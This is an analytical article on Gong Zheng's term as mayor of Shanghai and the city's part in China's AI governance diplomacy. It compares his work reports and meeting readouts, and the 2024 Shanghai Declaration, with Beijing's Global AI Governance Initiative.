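# Gong Zheng and Shanghai's role in China's AI governance diplomacy

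## The mayor's office and the line set in Beijing

Gong Zheng is a Chinese politician who was mayor of Shanghai from March 2020 to September 2026. During his term, the World AI Conference (WAIC), a conference and trade fair held in the city every year since 2018, became China's main diplomatic event on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Any mayor of the city would have had to speak publicly about AI governance, the rules and institutions governments use to try to steer how AI is developed and used. Gong's freedom to decide what he said depended first of all on his office.

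Gong spent more than half of his career in the customs service. He joined the General Administration of Customs in 1982, ran the Shenzhen customs office from 2001 and became a deputy director of the national administration in 2003. In 2008 he moved to provincial government as a vice-governor of Zhejiang, later headed the party committee of its capital, Hangzhou, and was governor of Shandong from 2017 to 2020. He took over in Shanghai on 23 March 2020 and resigned on 4 September 2026. His successor, Zhu Zhongming, a former vice-minister of finance, was acting mayor until the city's legislature elected him on 30 September, according to The Beijing News' *朱忠明当选上海市市长* (2026). On 6 November Gong became a vice-chair of the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, according to the official list of appointments, Xinhua's *受权发布丨全国人民代表大会常务委员会任命名单*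 (2026). *人事观察｜上海原市长龚正等12名正省级高官转岗全国人大* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, counts Gong among twelve heads of provincial party committees or governments who had recently stepped down, all of whom moved to committees of the legislature. So his transfer is no evidence of how Beijing judged his work on AI.

### What a Shanghai mayor can decide

Shanghai is one of four Chinese cities that answer directly to the central government and rank as provinces. Its mayor runs the city government, which matters a good deal to the AI industry. By June 2024, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024), the city had a 3.1 billion yuan AI investment fund with stakes in 12 other funds. It also had an incubator that had attracted more than 80 companies working on foundation models, the large general-purpose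 systems behind products such as chatbots. Shanghai had issued the country's first provincial-level AI regulations and was drafting technical standards. By the city's figures, the output of its AI industry grew from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to more than 380 billion in 2023.

The mayor ranks below the party secretary, who heads the city's Communist Party committee. Gong served under Li Qiang until 2022 and then under Chen Jining. Official reports list officials by rank. When Xi Jinping toured Shanghai in late 2023, Xinhua's *充分发挥龙头带动和示范引领作用* (2023) named Chen first among his companions, as a member of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, and Gong second, as mayor. The mayor is usually also a deputy secretary of the same party committee, which makes him the secretary's subordinate in the party as well as his junior in protocol. On the day Zhu Zhongming took over,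 he promised to work under the strong leadership of the municipal party committee, according to the summary of his speech in Shanghai Municipal Government's *市十六届人大常委会第三十三次会议决定，朱忠明任上海市副市长、代理市长* (2026). The chair of the city legislature's standing committee used the same phrase in her reply. The summary covers economic targets, lawful administration, welfare and clean government but does not mention AI, though WAICO had been established only that July.

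The mayor has no authority over foreign policy. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by Xinhua, places all conduct of foreign relations under the party's centralized leadership (Article 5) and assigns policymaking to a central leading body for foreign affairs (Article 9). The State Council, China's cabinet, manages foreign affairs and concludes treaties (Article 12), while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs guides and coordinates local governments' international exchanges (Article 14). Provinces and province-level cities may carry out such exchanges only "within the specific scope of mandate authorized by the central authorities" (Article 16).

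The law came into force in July 2023, halfway through Gong's term, but he was already working this way. When he led a Shanghai delegation to Indonesia in April 2023, the stated purpose was to carry out an understanding between Xi and Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo. A mayor can host, organize and fund a diplomatic meeting, but others decide what China proposes and signs there. Influence may also run the other way, since a city that wants an international headquarters can lobby for one, and such lobbying inside the Chinese system leaves few public traces. But because the decisions are made by others, any claim that a mayor of Shanghai has his own foreign policy needs evidence.

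### The national line in six elements

The central leadership's positions on AI governance (the national line) are spread over speeches, UN documents and plans. Their core is a short text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. That same day, according to China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*, a foreign ministry spokesperson presented it as a blueprint for international discussion and rule-making and placed it beside Xi's three broader initiatives on development, security and civilization. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Shanghai's part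 was to pass the text on. The city's planning agency posted the Chinese version on its website, in Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), on the same date as the foreign ministry's English version.

The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. Several of these (privacy, non-discrimination, ethical review) could appear in almost any government's statement on AI, so their appearance in a Shanghai speech would prove little. The table compares six more useful elements with the speech that Li Qiang, by then premier, gave to open the 2024 conference in Shanghai, as summarized in the ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024).

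| Element | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Li Qiang in Shanghai, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Development together with safety | Equal emphasis on development and security | Support for innovation, and "great importance" for security and governance |
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
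| Equal rights for all countries | Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size, strength or social system | An open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development |
| Capacity building | Assistance to developing countries, to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it | Help for developing countries with capacity building, under that name |
| A role for the United Nations | Support for discussions in the UN framework about an international institution | An international mechanism with universal participation; the UN figures only as the place where China proposed a resolution |
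| Opposition to exclusive blocs | Opposition to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | No direct counterpart; a call for stable supply chains and free trade in equipment |

The pairing of development with safety is the easiest element to recognize, but its English translations can mislead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and official translators use either. A Shanghai text that has "safety" where a ministry text has "security" is therefore not departing from Beijing's line.

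The Initiative covers human control in one clause of a proposal about testing systems according to their level of risk. The proposal also demands that developers make their systems easier to explain and predict, and that people can review, monitor and trace them. The ministry did not define control or describe how anyone would verify it. Li's term "controllable" is even vaguer because it leaves open who controls the systems.

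The Initiative includes helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI, but it does not use the phrase "capacity building". The phrase became prominent in 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on cooperation in AI capacity building, which Li cited in Shanghai. The national line was therefore still growing after October 2023, so any Shanghai text should be compared with the line as it stood on the date of that text.

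In the Initiative, the ministry wrote only that China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an institution to govern AI, which is well short of giving the UN a central role. China's general diplomacy does give it that role. Under Article 19 of the Law on Foreign Relations, the country upholds an international system with the United Nations at its core, but the article covers foreign relations as a whole and has nothing specific to AI. A later statement that makes the UN the main forum for governing AI is therefore consistent with China's general position but goes further than the 2023 text.

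Opposition to exclusive blocs is the most distinctive of the six. The Initiative opposes drawing ideological lines, forming groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and using coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and no other target seems likely. Few governments other than China's would use this wording, so finding it in a local official's speech would be good evidence of the speech's source.

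Their absence would mean much less. The ministry's summary of the premier's 2024 speech to guests including a former president of Brazil and the head of a UN agency has nothing so pointed. Neither does *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (Cao, 2025), which reports that in his 2025 speech Li spoke of a balance between development and security, called global AI governance fragmented and offered cooperation on open-source software. Both accounts are abridged, and the full speeches may contain more. Still, if the premier can leave out an element before a foreign audience, a mayor who does the same is hardly dissenting. A text from Shanghai would show independence only if it contradicted the line or added something Beijing had not yet said.

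### How Shanghai received its assignment

The conference predates both the Initiative and Gong's time as mayor. When it first opened, on 17 September 2018, he was still governor of Shandong. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) lists the hosts as the Shanghai government and six national bodies: the economic planning commission, the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, and the academies of sciences and of engineering. The foreign ministry was not among them. Experts and business people from nearly 40 countries and regions took part, as did more than 200 AI companies.

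Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reports that Xi sent a letter to the 2018 World AI Conference. He wrote that AI raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, that countries had to work on them together, and that China was ready to join others in promoting development, safeguarding security and sharing the results. The letter already paired development with security and offered cooperation, as the later national line would. The published summaries do not mention any task for Shanghai. Li Qiang, then the city's party secretary, read the letter aloud and drew a largely economic lesson from it, that Shanghai should become a place where AI research, applications and talent gather.

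The seventh edition, in July 2024, was renamed the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Its hosts also changed and now included eight national bodies besides the city, with the foreign ministry listed first. At the city's press briefing that June, a vice-mayor, Chen Jie, presented the preparations, and a foreign ministry official joined her to answer questions. Li Qiang, premier since 2023, had promoted the conference at Davos in January. The trade fair continued as before, with more than 500 companies, including Tesla and Microsoft, on 52,000 square meters. But one of the three main forums was now on global governance, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The foreign ministry's report on the opening lists Chen Jining, the party secretary, among those present but does not mention Gong. The omission follows protocol and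 does not prove that he was absent, but it suggests that a mayor is not very visible at such an event when the premier attends.

This was the first edition after the Initiative. The change of hosts suggests that Beijing needed a place to present its AI governance program every year and turned to Shanghai's conference, which was already running and had an international audience. The city kept the organizational work and most of the industrial content, and the foreign ministry added the diplomatic part.

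Xi gave Shanghai an explicit instruction about governance only on 29 April 2025, when he visited the city's incubator for foundation models, four days after a Politburo study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) reports that he spoke mostly about the industry's explosive growth, its young workforce, and the need for policy support and talent. Shanghai officials and newspapers have since quoted his sentence about the city itself, which Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) gives in English. It says that Shanghai should "strive to take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance" and so set an example for other regions.

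The Chinese sentence ends with a general phrase about producing a demonstration effect and does not include the words "for other regions." The translators at Fudan University in Shanghai evidently understood Xi to mean an example for the rest of China, and the first local commentary had a similar slant. Pan (2025), writing in a Shanghai newspaper the day after the visit, thought it significant that Xi had mentioned governance as well as technology, and took this to mean that the city should look for new ways to combine efficiency with fairness and innovation with safety. The article hardly touches on diplomacy. Taken by itself, Xi's instruction was as much about how Shanghai regulates its own companies as about its role in hosting foreign governments.

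Three months later, at the opening of the 2025 conference, Li Qiang announced that China proposed a world AI cooperation organization and was considering Shanghai as its seat. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech in person. *从上海，读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (Li and Shen, 2026), a commentary in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, presents these events as a single story that begins with the 2018 letter, continues with the 2024 governance agenda and the 2025 instruction, and ends with the new organization. It also includes three other international bodies that settled in the city during this period, among them an AI cooperation center for China and its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies. The dates are right, but the impression that there was a plan from the start is harder to support. In 2018 the foreign ministry was not even a host, and the letter that now serves as the founding document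 dealt with what countries should do together and left Shanghai out.

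## What Gong Zheng said about AI governance

There is little public record of what Gong himself said about AI governance. The main evidence is three documents from his last year in office: the annual work report he delivered as a speech on 3 February 2026, and the readouts (official summaries) of closed meetings he chaired on 14 and 27 July. The published texts contain only one clause on global AI governance, and it is not a quotation from Gong, because Chinese readouts attribute nearly every sentence to "the meeting".

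### The work reports

Every winter the mayor reads a work report to the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, reviewing the past year and setting targets for the next. The mayor speaks in the first person but for the whole government. Gong opened the 2024 report, which 文汇报 (2024) printed, with the customary statement that he was reporting on behalf of the Shanghai government. He then presented the year's results as achieved under the decisions of the central leadership and the "strong leadership" of the city party committee. A mayor would probably not use this report to present his own ideas about AI.

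The AI targets in the 2026 report are industrial. *Shanghai accelerates 'AI+' integration, innovation in key industries in 2026* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Gong promised to step up the "AI+" program, which spreads AI through the rest of the economy. The city would build more computing capacity, collect industry-specific data and develop "vertical" models, which serve a single industry. It would also open at least 50 advanced smart factories within the year and encourage businesses built around AI from the start. A two-page summary in the *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai newspaper, also lists large industrial projects in AI, chips and biomedicine, and further support for the foundation-model incubator that Xi visited in 2025. The summary does use the word "governance" in connection with AI, but in reference to a large model for managing urban space.

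The newspaper's summary does not mention global AI governance, the World AI Conference or WAICO, although Li Qiang had named Shanghai as WAICO's likely seat six months earlier. It does list the import expo, a world skills competition, the track cycling world championships and the city's first contest for travel itineraries, so the omission was not due to a lack of room for events. Because the summary reduces a long speech to headings and targets, the speech itself may have included a sentence on the conference. It is safer to conclude only that neither the conference nor the organization was among the report's headline commitments for 2026.

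Judging by their published figures and headings, earlier reports treat AI in much the same way. In the 2024 report, Gong listed AI, chips and biomedicine as three "leading industries" that had together reached 1.6 trillion yuan. By the 2026 report the three had passed 2 trillion, according to 中国证券报 (2026), a financial daily. AI is the smaller part of these totals, at roughly a quarter of the 2023 figure by the city's own count. The *Xinmin Evening News* summary of the 2025 report begins with consumption, 240 billion yuan of investment in major projects, and foreign trade, and the 2026 summary keeps that order. Among its opening items, the closest to a technology target is for state-owned companies to earn about 30 percent of their revenue from emerging and future industries.

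### Two meetings in July 2026

On 14 July, three days before the conference opened, Gong chaired an executive meeting of the city government, the regular session at which the mayor and vice-mayors approve plans. 第一财经's *上海市政府常务会议部署，全力推进2026世界人工智能大会筹备冲刺阶段各项任务* (2026) carries the readout, which has two main items. These are the last preparations for the conference and a plan against farm pollution that covers manure, straw and pesticide packaging in detail.

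The readout's item on the conference begins by saying that the event carries an important national mission of cooperation and exchange with other countries in AI. It does not explain what the mission consists of or what the city should do about it. The rest of the item is about the fair. Officials were to plan product debuts carefully and make the conference a "weathervane" for AI technology with credibility around the world. They were to rehearse major events in full, work from checklists, and use AI throughout the venue to demonstrate the technology. Other instructions covered five networks, for venture capital, business contacts, knowledge, young entrepreneurs and companies expanding abroad, which the city wanted to attract important companies and turn exhibits into products quickly.

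The readout does not mention AI risk or WAICO. This omission is weak evidence of indifference, since the city government was the natural body to handle the necessary checklists. The omission also fits the division of labor between the city and the foreign ministry since 2024.

Gong chaired the 27 July meeting as secretary of the government's party leadership group, the committee of senior party members inside the city government. The group met to "convey and study" the results of a plenum, or full meeting, that the city party committee had held that month. According to the readout in 第一财经, the group should be a good "construction crew leader" and carry out the major tasks that Xi and the central leadership had given Shanghai. The metaphor also fits the mayor's office as a whole, which is responsible for carrying out plans that others make.

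AI was the second of three tasks, after basic research and before running a very large city. Shanghai was to become an "innovation highland" for AI with global influence, guided by "what the country needs and what Shanghai can do". The readout then describes the right path for AI in five parts, followed by a sentence on its use in industry. That sentence covers upgrading traditional industries, growing emerging ones and cultivating future ones, and ends with a call to promote "a fair and reasonable global AI governance system".

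It is fairly clear how this language reached the city government. On 20 July the standing committee of the city party committee met to study Xi's instructions from his visit to Shanghai and his speech at the conference. The plenum set the city's tasks, and Gong's group took them up a week after the standing committee met. Later texts from other officials help separate the shared wording from anything particular to Gong. On 25 August the party secretary, Chen Jining, chaired a study session on AI at which Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lectured. 第一财经 reported the session in detail. On 10 September Zhu Zhongming, then acting mayor, toured the exhibition at a financial technology conference, and the Shanghai Municipal Government published a summary of his remarks.

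| | 27 July, Gong chairing | 25 August, Chen Jining | 10 September, Zhu Zhongming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority cited | Xi's remarks in Shanghai; the plenum | Xi's statements on AI, especially his conference speech; the plenum | Xi's remarks in Shanghai; the plans of the city party committee |
| Goal for the city | A highland for AI innovation with global influence | A highland for innovation in AI "development and governance" | The same as on 25 August |
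| Path for AI | Independent innovation, applications in the lead, a coordinated ecosystem, openness and mutual benefit, safety and controllability | The same five phrases in the same order | None |
| Industry | Promote research, industry and applications; upgrade traditional industries, expand emerging ones, cultivate future ones | A longer program for manufacturing, services, computing and data | Almost the same sentence as on 27 July, with a clause added on opening up valuable uses |
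| Governance | A "fair and reasonable" global system | Graded regulation, testing standards, support for WAICO | Shanghai to be in front in AI "development and governance" |

Chen's text came a month after Gong's meeting, so the match alone does not prove who borrowed from whom. But Chen tied his remarks on AI to the plenum's plans, and Gong's group had met to pass on the results of the same plenum. The five-part formula therefore almost certainly came from the party committee. Gong was a deputy secretary of that committee and may have helped draft the formula, though the public texts do not show whether he did.

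The last step, tracing individual phrases from the plenum back to Xi, is harder because the readout cites his Shanghai remarks as a whole and does not attribute any specific words to him. Chinese leaders had used "fair and reasonable" for years before the July meetings to describe the international order they want, and the 27 July readout applies the phrase to AI. Chen's August remarks, as reported, do not include it.

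### How the documents compare with the national line

The table compares the three documents with the six elements drawn earlier from the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the work report column, "None" means that the press accounts contain no matching passage.

| Element | Work report, 3 February 2026 (speech) | 14 July 2026 (readout) | 27 July 2026 (readout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development together with safety | Development only | Development only | Both, in the five-part formula |
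| Human control | None | None | "Controllable", without saying by whom |
| Equal rights for all countries | None | None | At most implied by "fair and reasonable" |
| Capacity building | None | None | None |
| A role for the United Nations | None | None | None |
| Opposition to exclusive blocs | None | None | None |
| Added by the city | Computing, data, industry models, 50 smart factories | Product debuts, event services, investment networks | Shanghai's tasks in upgrading industry |

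The national line is a program for relations between states, and most of it is absent from Gong's statements. He does not mention help for developing countries, the United Nations or the complaint about exclusive groups. His additions are all local and economic. None of them contradicts Beijing or proposes anything about governance that Beijing had not already proposed. By the test set out earlier, the documents contain no sign of an independent position.

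The one apparent reference to AI safety in the 27 July readout is the phrase *anquan kekong*, which can mean "safe and controllable", close to the wording of Li Qiang's 2024 speech. Chinese regulators have also long used it for information technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Here it probably refers at least partly to the supply of chips and software, because it ends a list that begins with independent innovation and follows a passage about scientific self-reliance. Nothing in the readout refers specifically to people keeping control of AI systems. The paragraph on safety deals with industrial accidents, floods, typhoons and social stability.

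Chen's August remarks are much more detailed. He called for research on key AI safety technologies, regulation graded by category and level, and faster work on testing standards. He also wanted the city to help WAICO begin operating. Chen made these proposals in the same summer and under the same national instructions as Gong, so those instructions did not require the July readouts to be brief. They may have been brief because Gong's session covered all government business, while Chen's was only about AI.

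### Who spoke for Shanghai

Chen Jining was often the Shanghai leader who spoke publicly about AI governance. He spoke at the opening of the 2023 conference, which Gong attended, according to Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). Protocol alone could explain that.

On 24 July 2025, two days before the conference opened, Chen received a group of its expert guests, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics whose research underlies modern AI and who is one of the best-known people warning of its dangers. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025), Chen told them that the aim was a robust framework for governing AI that would steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". On the same day, Gong met the president of Madagascar's Senate and discussed trade, industrial investment and exchanges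 between local governments.

Gong did bring up AI that week with a different guest, Majed Al Romaithi of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. At their meeting on 22 July, he encouraged the fund to expand in Shanghai and named AI as a field for cooperation with the city's companies, alongside green development, healthcare and high-end services. This matches the view of AI in the work reports and is a natural one to put to an investor. The published account of the meeting has nothing on rules or risks. One week of appointments is a small sample, though, and the city's summaries of these meetings are only four or five sentences each.

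A vice-mayor, Chen Jie, handled the detailed public presentation of the conference. She briefed the press on it in 2024 and again on 7 July 2026. 唐 (2026) reported in *超300款产品全球首发！2026世界人工智能大会即将在上海举行* that at the 2026 briefing she described both the preparations and the state of the AI industry. Ten days later, at the afternoon session of the main forum, she too spoke about industry, promising breakthroughs in frontier models, AI chips and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, according to STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper.

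Gong was in office for seven editions of the conference and may well have given a welcome or chaired a session at some of them, but such remarks would matter here only if they dealt with governance at some length. It is well documented that Chen Jining spoke about governance to foreign experts and Chen Jie explained the conference to journalists, while Gong chaired the meetings that organized it. Chen Jining and Gong belonged to the same party committee and followed the same instructions, which is a reason to expect similar statements from Gong but not evidence that he made them.

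### Agreement or the duties of the office

Gong may have repeated the party's wording because he agreed with it, because his office required it, or both. The wording should have stayed the same under the next mayor if it came with the job, and changed if it expressed Gong's own convictions.

Much of Gong's wording remained in use under acting mayor Zhu Zhongming. On 10 September, six days after becoming acting mayor, Zhu spoke about AI at a financial technology fair. His sentence on research, industry and applications, and on traditional, emerging and future industries, was almost word for word the one from Gong's meeting of 27 July. The phrase "correct view of political achievement" appears in both the readout of that meeting and Zhu's speech on taking office. Zhu's speech also shares a slogan with Chen Jining's August remarks about shouldering responsibility for the country and being its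 vanguard.

Zhu made one change to the July sentence, replacing the fair global governance system at the end with Shanghai being at the forefront of every aspect of AI development and governance, which is nearly Xi's 2025 instruction to the city. So a mayor, or his staff, had some choice of emphasis, though only between two approved phrases. An audience of bankers and technology companies is enough reason to prefer the one about Shanghai.

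The comparison suggests that duty explains the wording. The evidence is limited because it rests on one statement by Zhu, and the same officials may have drafted the texts for both mayors. The comparison also doesn't show what either mayor believed, since a mayor could have issued the same readout whether he fully believed the national line or had never thought about it.

Readouts are particularly poor evidence of what Gong thought. They give the agreed result of a meeting but leave out who proposed an idea, who objected and how long it was discussed. Their omissions are also hard to interpret. The 14 July readout ends with the remark that the meeting "also studied other matters", which could have included WAICO. Gong may have worried a great deal about AI risk and kept it out of a document about event planning, or he may have regarded the subject as the foreign ministry's business. An interview,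 an unscripted answer to a foreign visitor or an account by someone who worked with him would be better evidence than more readouts.

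## The 2024 Shanghai Declaration

Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the opening of the World AI Conference on 4 July 2024, according to Concordia AI (2024), an organization that works on AI safety in China. If Shanghai had its own position on AI governance, a declaration bearing the city's name would be more likely to reflect it than the readouts of Gong's meetings.

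### A trade fair with ministers

Earlier editions had mostly been about industry. The 2023 conference focused on connecting the world's AI companies and researchers and speeding up industrial cooperation, according to China Daily (2025). The 2024 conference added the High-Level Meeting and had the foreign ministry as a co-host. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries that discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety. Concordia counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107, compared with 10 of 133 the year before, so their share nearly doubled to 14 percent.

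The fair also drew over 300,000 visitors, nearly twice as many as in 2023, and companies signed 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024).

In his opening speech, Li Qiang called for joint research, free movement of data and equipment, wider access to AI, and coordinated rules and standards. AFP's *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024) placed this appeal in the context of China's rivalry with the United States, which had revoked licenses for some chip exports that April. On that reading, the call for free movement of equipment was aimed mainly at Washington.

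### What is in the declaration

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is about a thousand words long and has five parts. Nearly every sentence begins with "we".

The first part, on development, is the longest. It promises more research in fields from healthcare to ecology, technology transfer, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, and the spread of AI through industry, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining. It also promises to train AI professionals and to monitor and soften AI's effect on employment. It calls for data to flow freely but "in accordance with the law", which lets each government keep its existing controls. It also calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and the freedom to write their own AI laws, and for foreign suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to.

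The safety section opens with data security and privacy. It also covers tests graded by risk, ethical review, industry self-regulation, and technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The threats it lists are hacking, malware, disinformation, theft of personal data, and the use of AI by terrorists and organized crime. It does not specifically address loss of control over advanced AI systems, although scientists at the same conference discussed it at length.

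In its third part, on governance, the Shanghai Declaration supports a mechanism "of a global scope" with the United Nations as "the main channel" and a larger voice for developing countries. It calls on governments and professional bodies to share their testing and certification methods and to hold those who use AI accountable. The fourth part, on public participation, proposes public consultations and surveys on AI decisions and better public understanding of the technology. The last part covers quality of life, including biodiversity and care for the elderly.

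None of the five parts contains a deadline, a budget, a reporting duty or a body to follow up the promises.

### Who issued it and whom it binds

Official and press accounts disagree about whose declaration it is. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the conference issued it. China Daily published two different accounts on 5 July. *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) said that the city released the declaration, while *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) said that the conference adopted it. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) attributed the declaration's positions to China. So did Zhu (2024) in a Shanghai newspaper report, *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, which described the declaration as "representing China's stance".

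The published text has no list of signatories, and accounts of the opening describe no vote or signing. "Adopted" therefore probably means little more than that Chen read out or presented the text. The drafters seem to have expected support to come later, since the declaration ends with the hope of "positive responses" from governments, scientists and companies. There is no sign that any state signed it, and it is not binding on anyone, including China.

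The declaration was an announcement by its hosts and had no signatures, though it could have been a signed agreement. Eight months earlier, China had joined 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, in signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Three days before the Shanghai conference, the UN General Assembly had adopted China's resolution on capacity building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The foreign ministry was one of the conference's hosts and the premier was on stage, so the city is very unlikely to have issued anything that Beijing had not approved.

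### Borrowed wording and new wording

Much of the declaration's safety section repeats the Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word, including the clauses on graded testing, on reviewing and tracing AI systems, on using AI to prevent AI risks, and on terrorists and stolen data.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
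| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision", as the basis for using AI against AI risks |
| Exclusive blocs | Opposition to ideological lines, exclusive groups and coercive measures | "Avoid technical barriers"; opposition to "discriminatory and exclusive data training" |
| Sovereignty | Respect for sovereignty; no interference in other countries' affairs | Respect for other countries' laws, social systems and traditions, without the word "sovereignty" |
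| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | None |
| Open source | AI technologies available on open-source terms | None; exchange of research resources |
| United Nations | Discussions in the UN framework about an international institution | The UN as "the main channel" |
| Employment | None | Watch and mitigate the effect of AI |
| The public | Individuals may help promote governance | Public consultations, surveys and AI literacy |

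Most of what the drafters left out, especially the complaints about blocs and coercion, would have been awkward in front of foreign guests. Those complaints are also missing from the summary of Li's speech. The weaker wording on human control is more surprising. China's position probably had not changed, since Li had called human control a red line at Davos that January, as Concordia AI noted. But the Shanghai text does not show that China had asked developers to guarantee it.

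Several of the additions also came from the central government. The free flow of data and the concern about employment are both in Li's speech, and the larger role for the UN fits China's general diplomacy. The public consultations, the surveys and the care for the elderly are the most likely contributions from the city, but the foreign ministry may just as well have written them. Shanghai appears only in the title. The drafters did not mention its AI regulations, its laboratories or any future role for it, and one of their three examples for applying AI was mining, which is not a major industry in Shanghai.

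### Development before safety

Lu Chuanying, a scholar of internet governance at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank, said the declaration is rare among AI initiatives in putting the development of the AI industry before security (Jin and Qian, 2024, *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*).

He is right that development comes first. It has seven paragraphs, while safety has five, and the preamble also mentions AI's potential before its risks. But if the part on governance, which is largely about testing and accountability, counts as safety and the part on quality of life counts as development, the tally is nine paragraphs to eight. No sentence puts development above safety when the two conflict. The Declaration calls for development "while ensuring" safety, much like the Initiative's "equal emphasis" on both.

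Putting development first is unusual compared with the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on the risks of the most advanced AI. It is much less unusual for China, whose UN resolution on capacity building dates from the same week. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that policy advisers in China often quote an old party saying when they discuss AI, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On that view, development is itself a form of security, so putting it first does not mean giving security up. Lu's remark is best read as describing how China wanted to differ from Western-led texts.

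### The UN centre for AI in manufacturing

At the opening ceremony, Gerd Müller, head of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), and China's industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, also launched a "centre of excellence" for AI in industry and manufacturing. The centre belongs to an alliance of governments, companies and universities that UNIDO had started at the 2023 conference (UNIDO, 2023). Müller said it would promote good practice and the transfer of technology to developing countries (UNIDO, 2024). The industry ministry and the Shanghai government supported the centre, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute was to house it. Müller also met Gong, and they discussed the centre, chips, pharmaceuticals and the upgrading of older industries, subjects that fit the mayor's other statements on AI.

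The centre moved to a new site in the Minhang district in July 2025. *Global AI alliance's center of excellence opens in Minhang* (City News Service, 2025) reported that it was fully operational by then and had signed partnerships, including one for a medical AI center with a Macau institution. *Global AI cooperation hub opens at Grand NeoBay* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists the Technical University of Madrid and an AI institute from Singapore among the site's first tenants. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that officials from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe attended a workshop in Shanghai that October, where the host institute's director, Song Haitao, spoke about international cooperation.

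In November 2025, the UN agency signed a trust fund agreement for the centre with the host institute (UNIDO, 2025), which suggests that China funds at least part of the work. The centre's steering committee met on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. At the conference, the agency, the host institute, Tsinghua University, the British Standards Institution and others published a white paper on governing industrial AI (UNIDO, 2026). It sets out six principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and describes ways to assess how ready an AI system is for industrial use.

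The city government has called the centre the first international institution under the UN dedicated to AI cooperation. That description is generous, since the centre is a joint project with a Chinese ministry, a city and a local institute, and the agency plans similar centres in other countries. Müller had set the centre the purpose of helping factories and developing countries adopt AI. The announcements list openings, agreements, visitors and a publication, but give no figures for how many factories or countries have adopted AI with its help.

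### An opening on safety or a showcase for China

The case for a real opening on safety rests mostly on what scientists said at the conference. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington who also spoke there, called it the largest platform so far for China's growing concern with AI safety. Andrew Yao, probably the country's most respected computer scientist, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that research urgently needed to shift toward safety. Zhou's laboratory and influential policy advisers published a report proposing that governments pay for safety research and share the results internationally. But Gao Wen, another leading scientist, thought human-level AI was a distant prospect.

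Two weeks later, in its main policy document of the year, the party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan took this as a sign that the scientists' concern was reaching the party's top officials, but stressed that outsiders did not know which risks the leaders had in mind. His article does not discuss the declaration.

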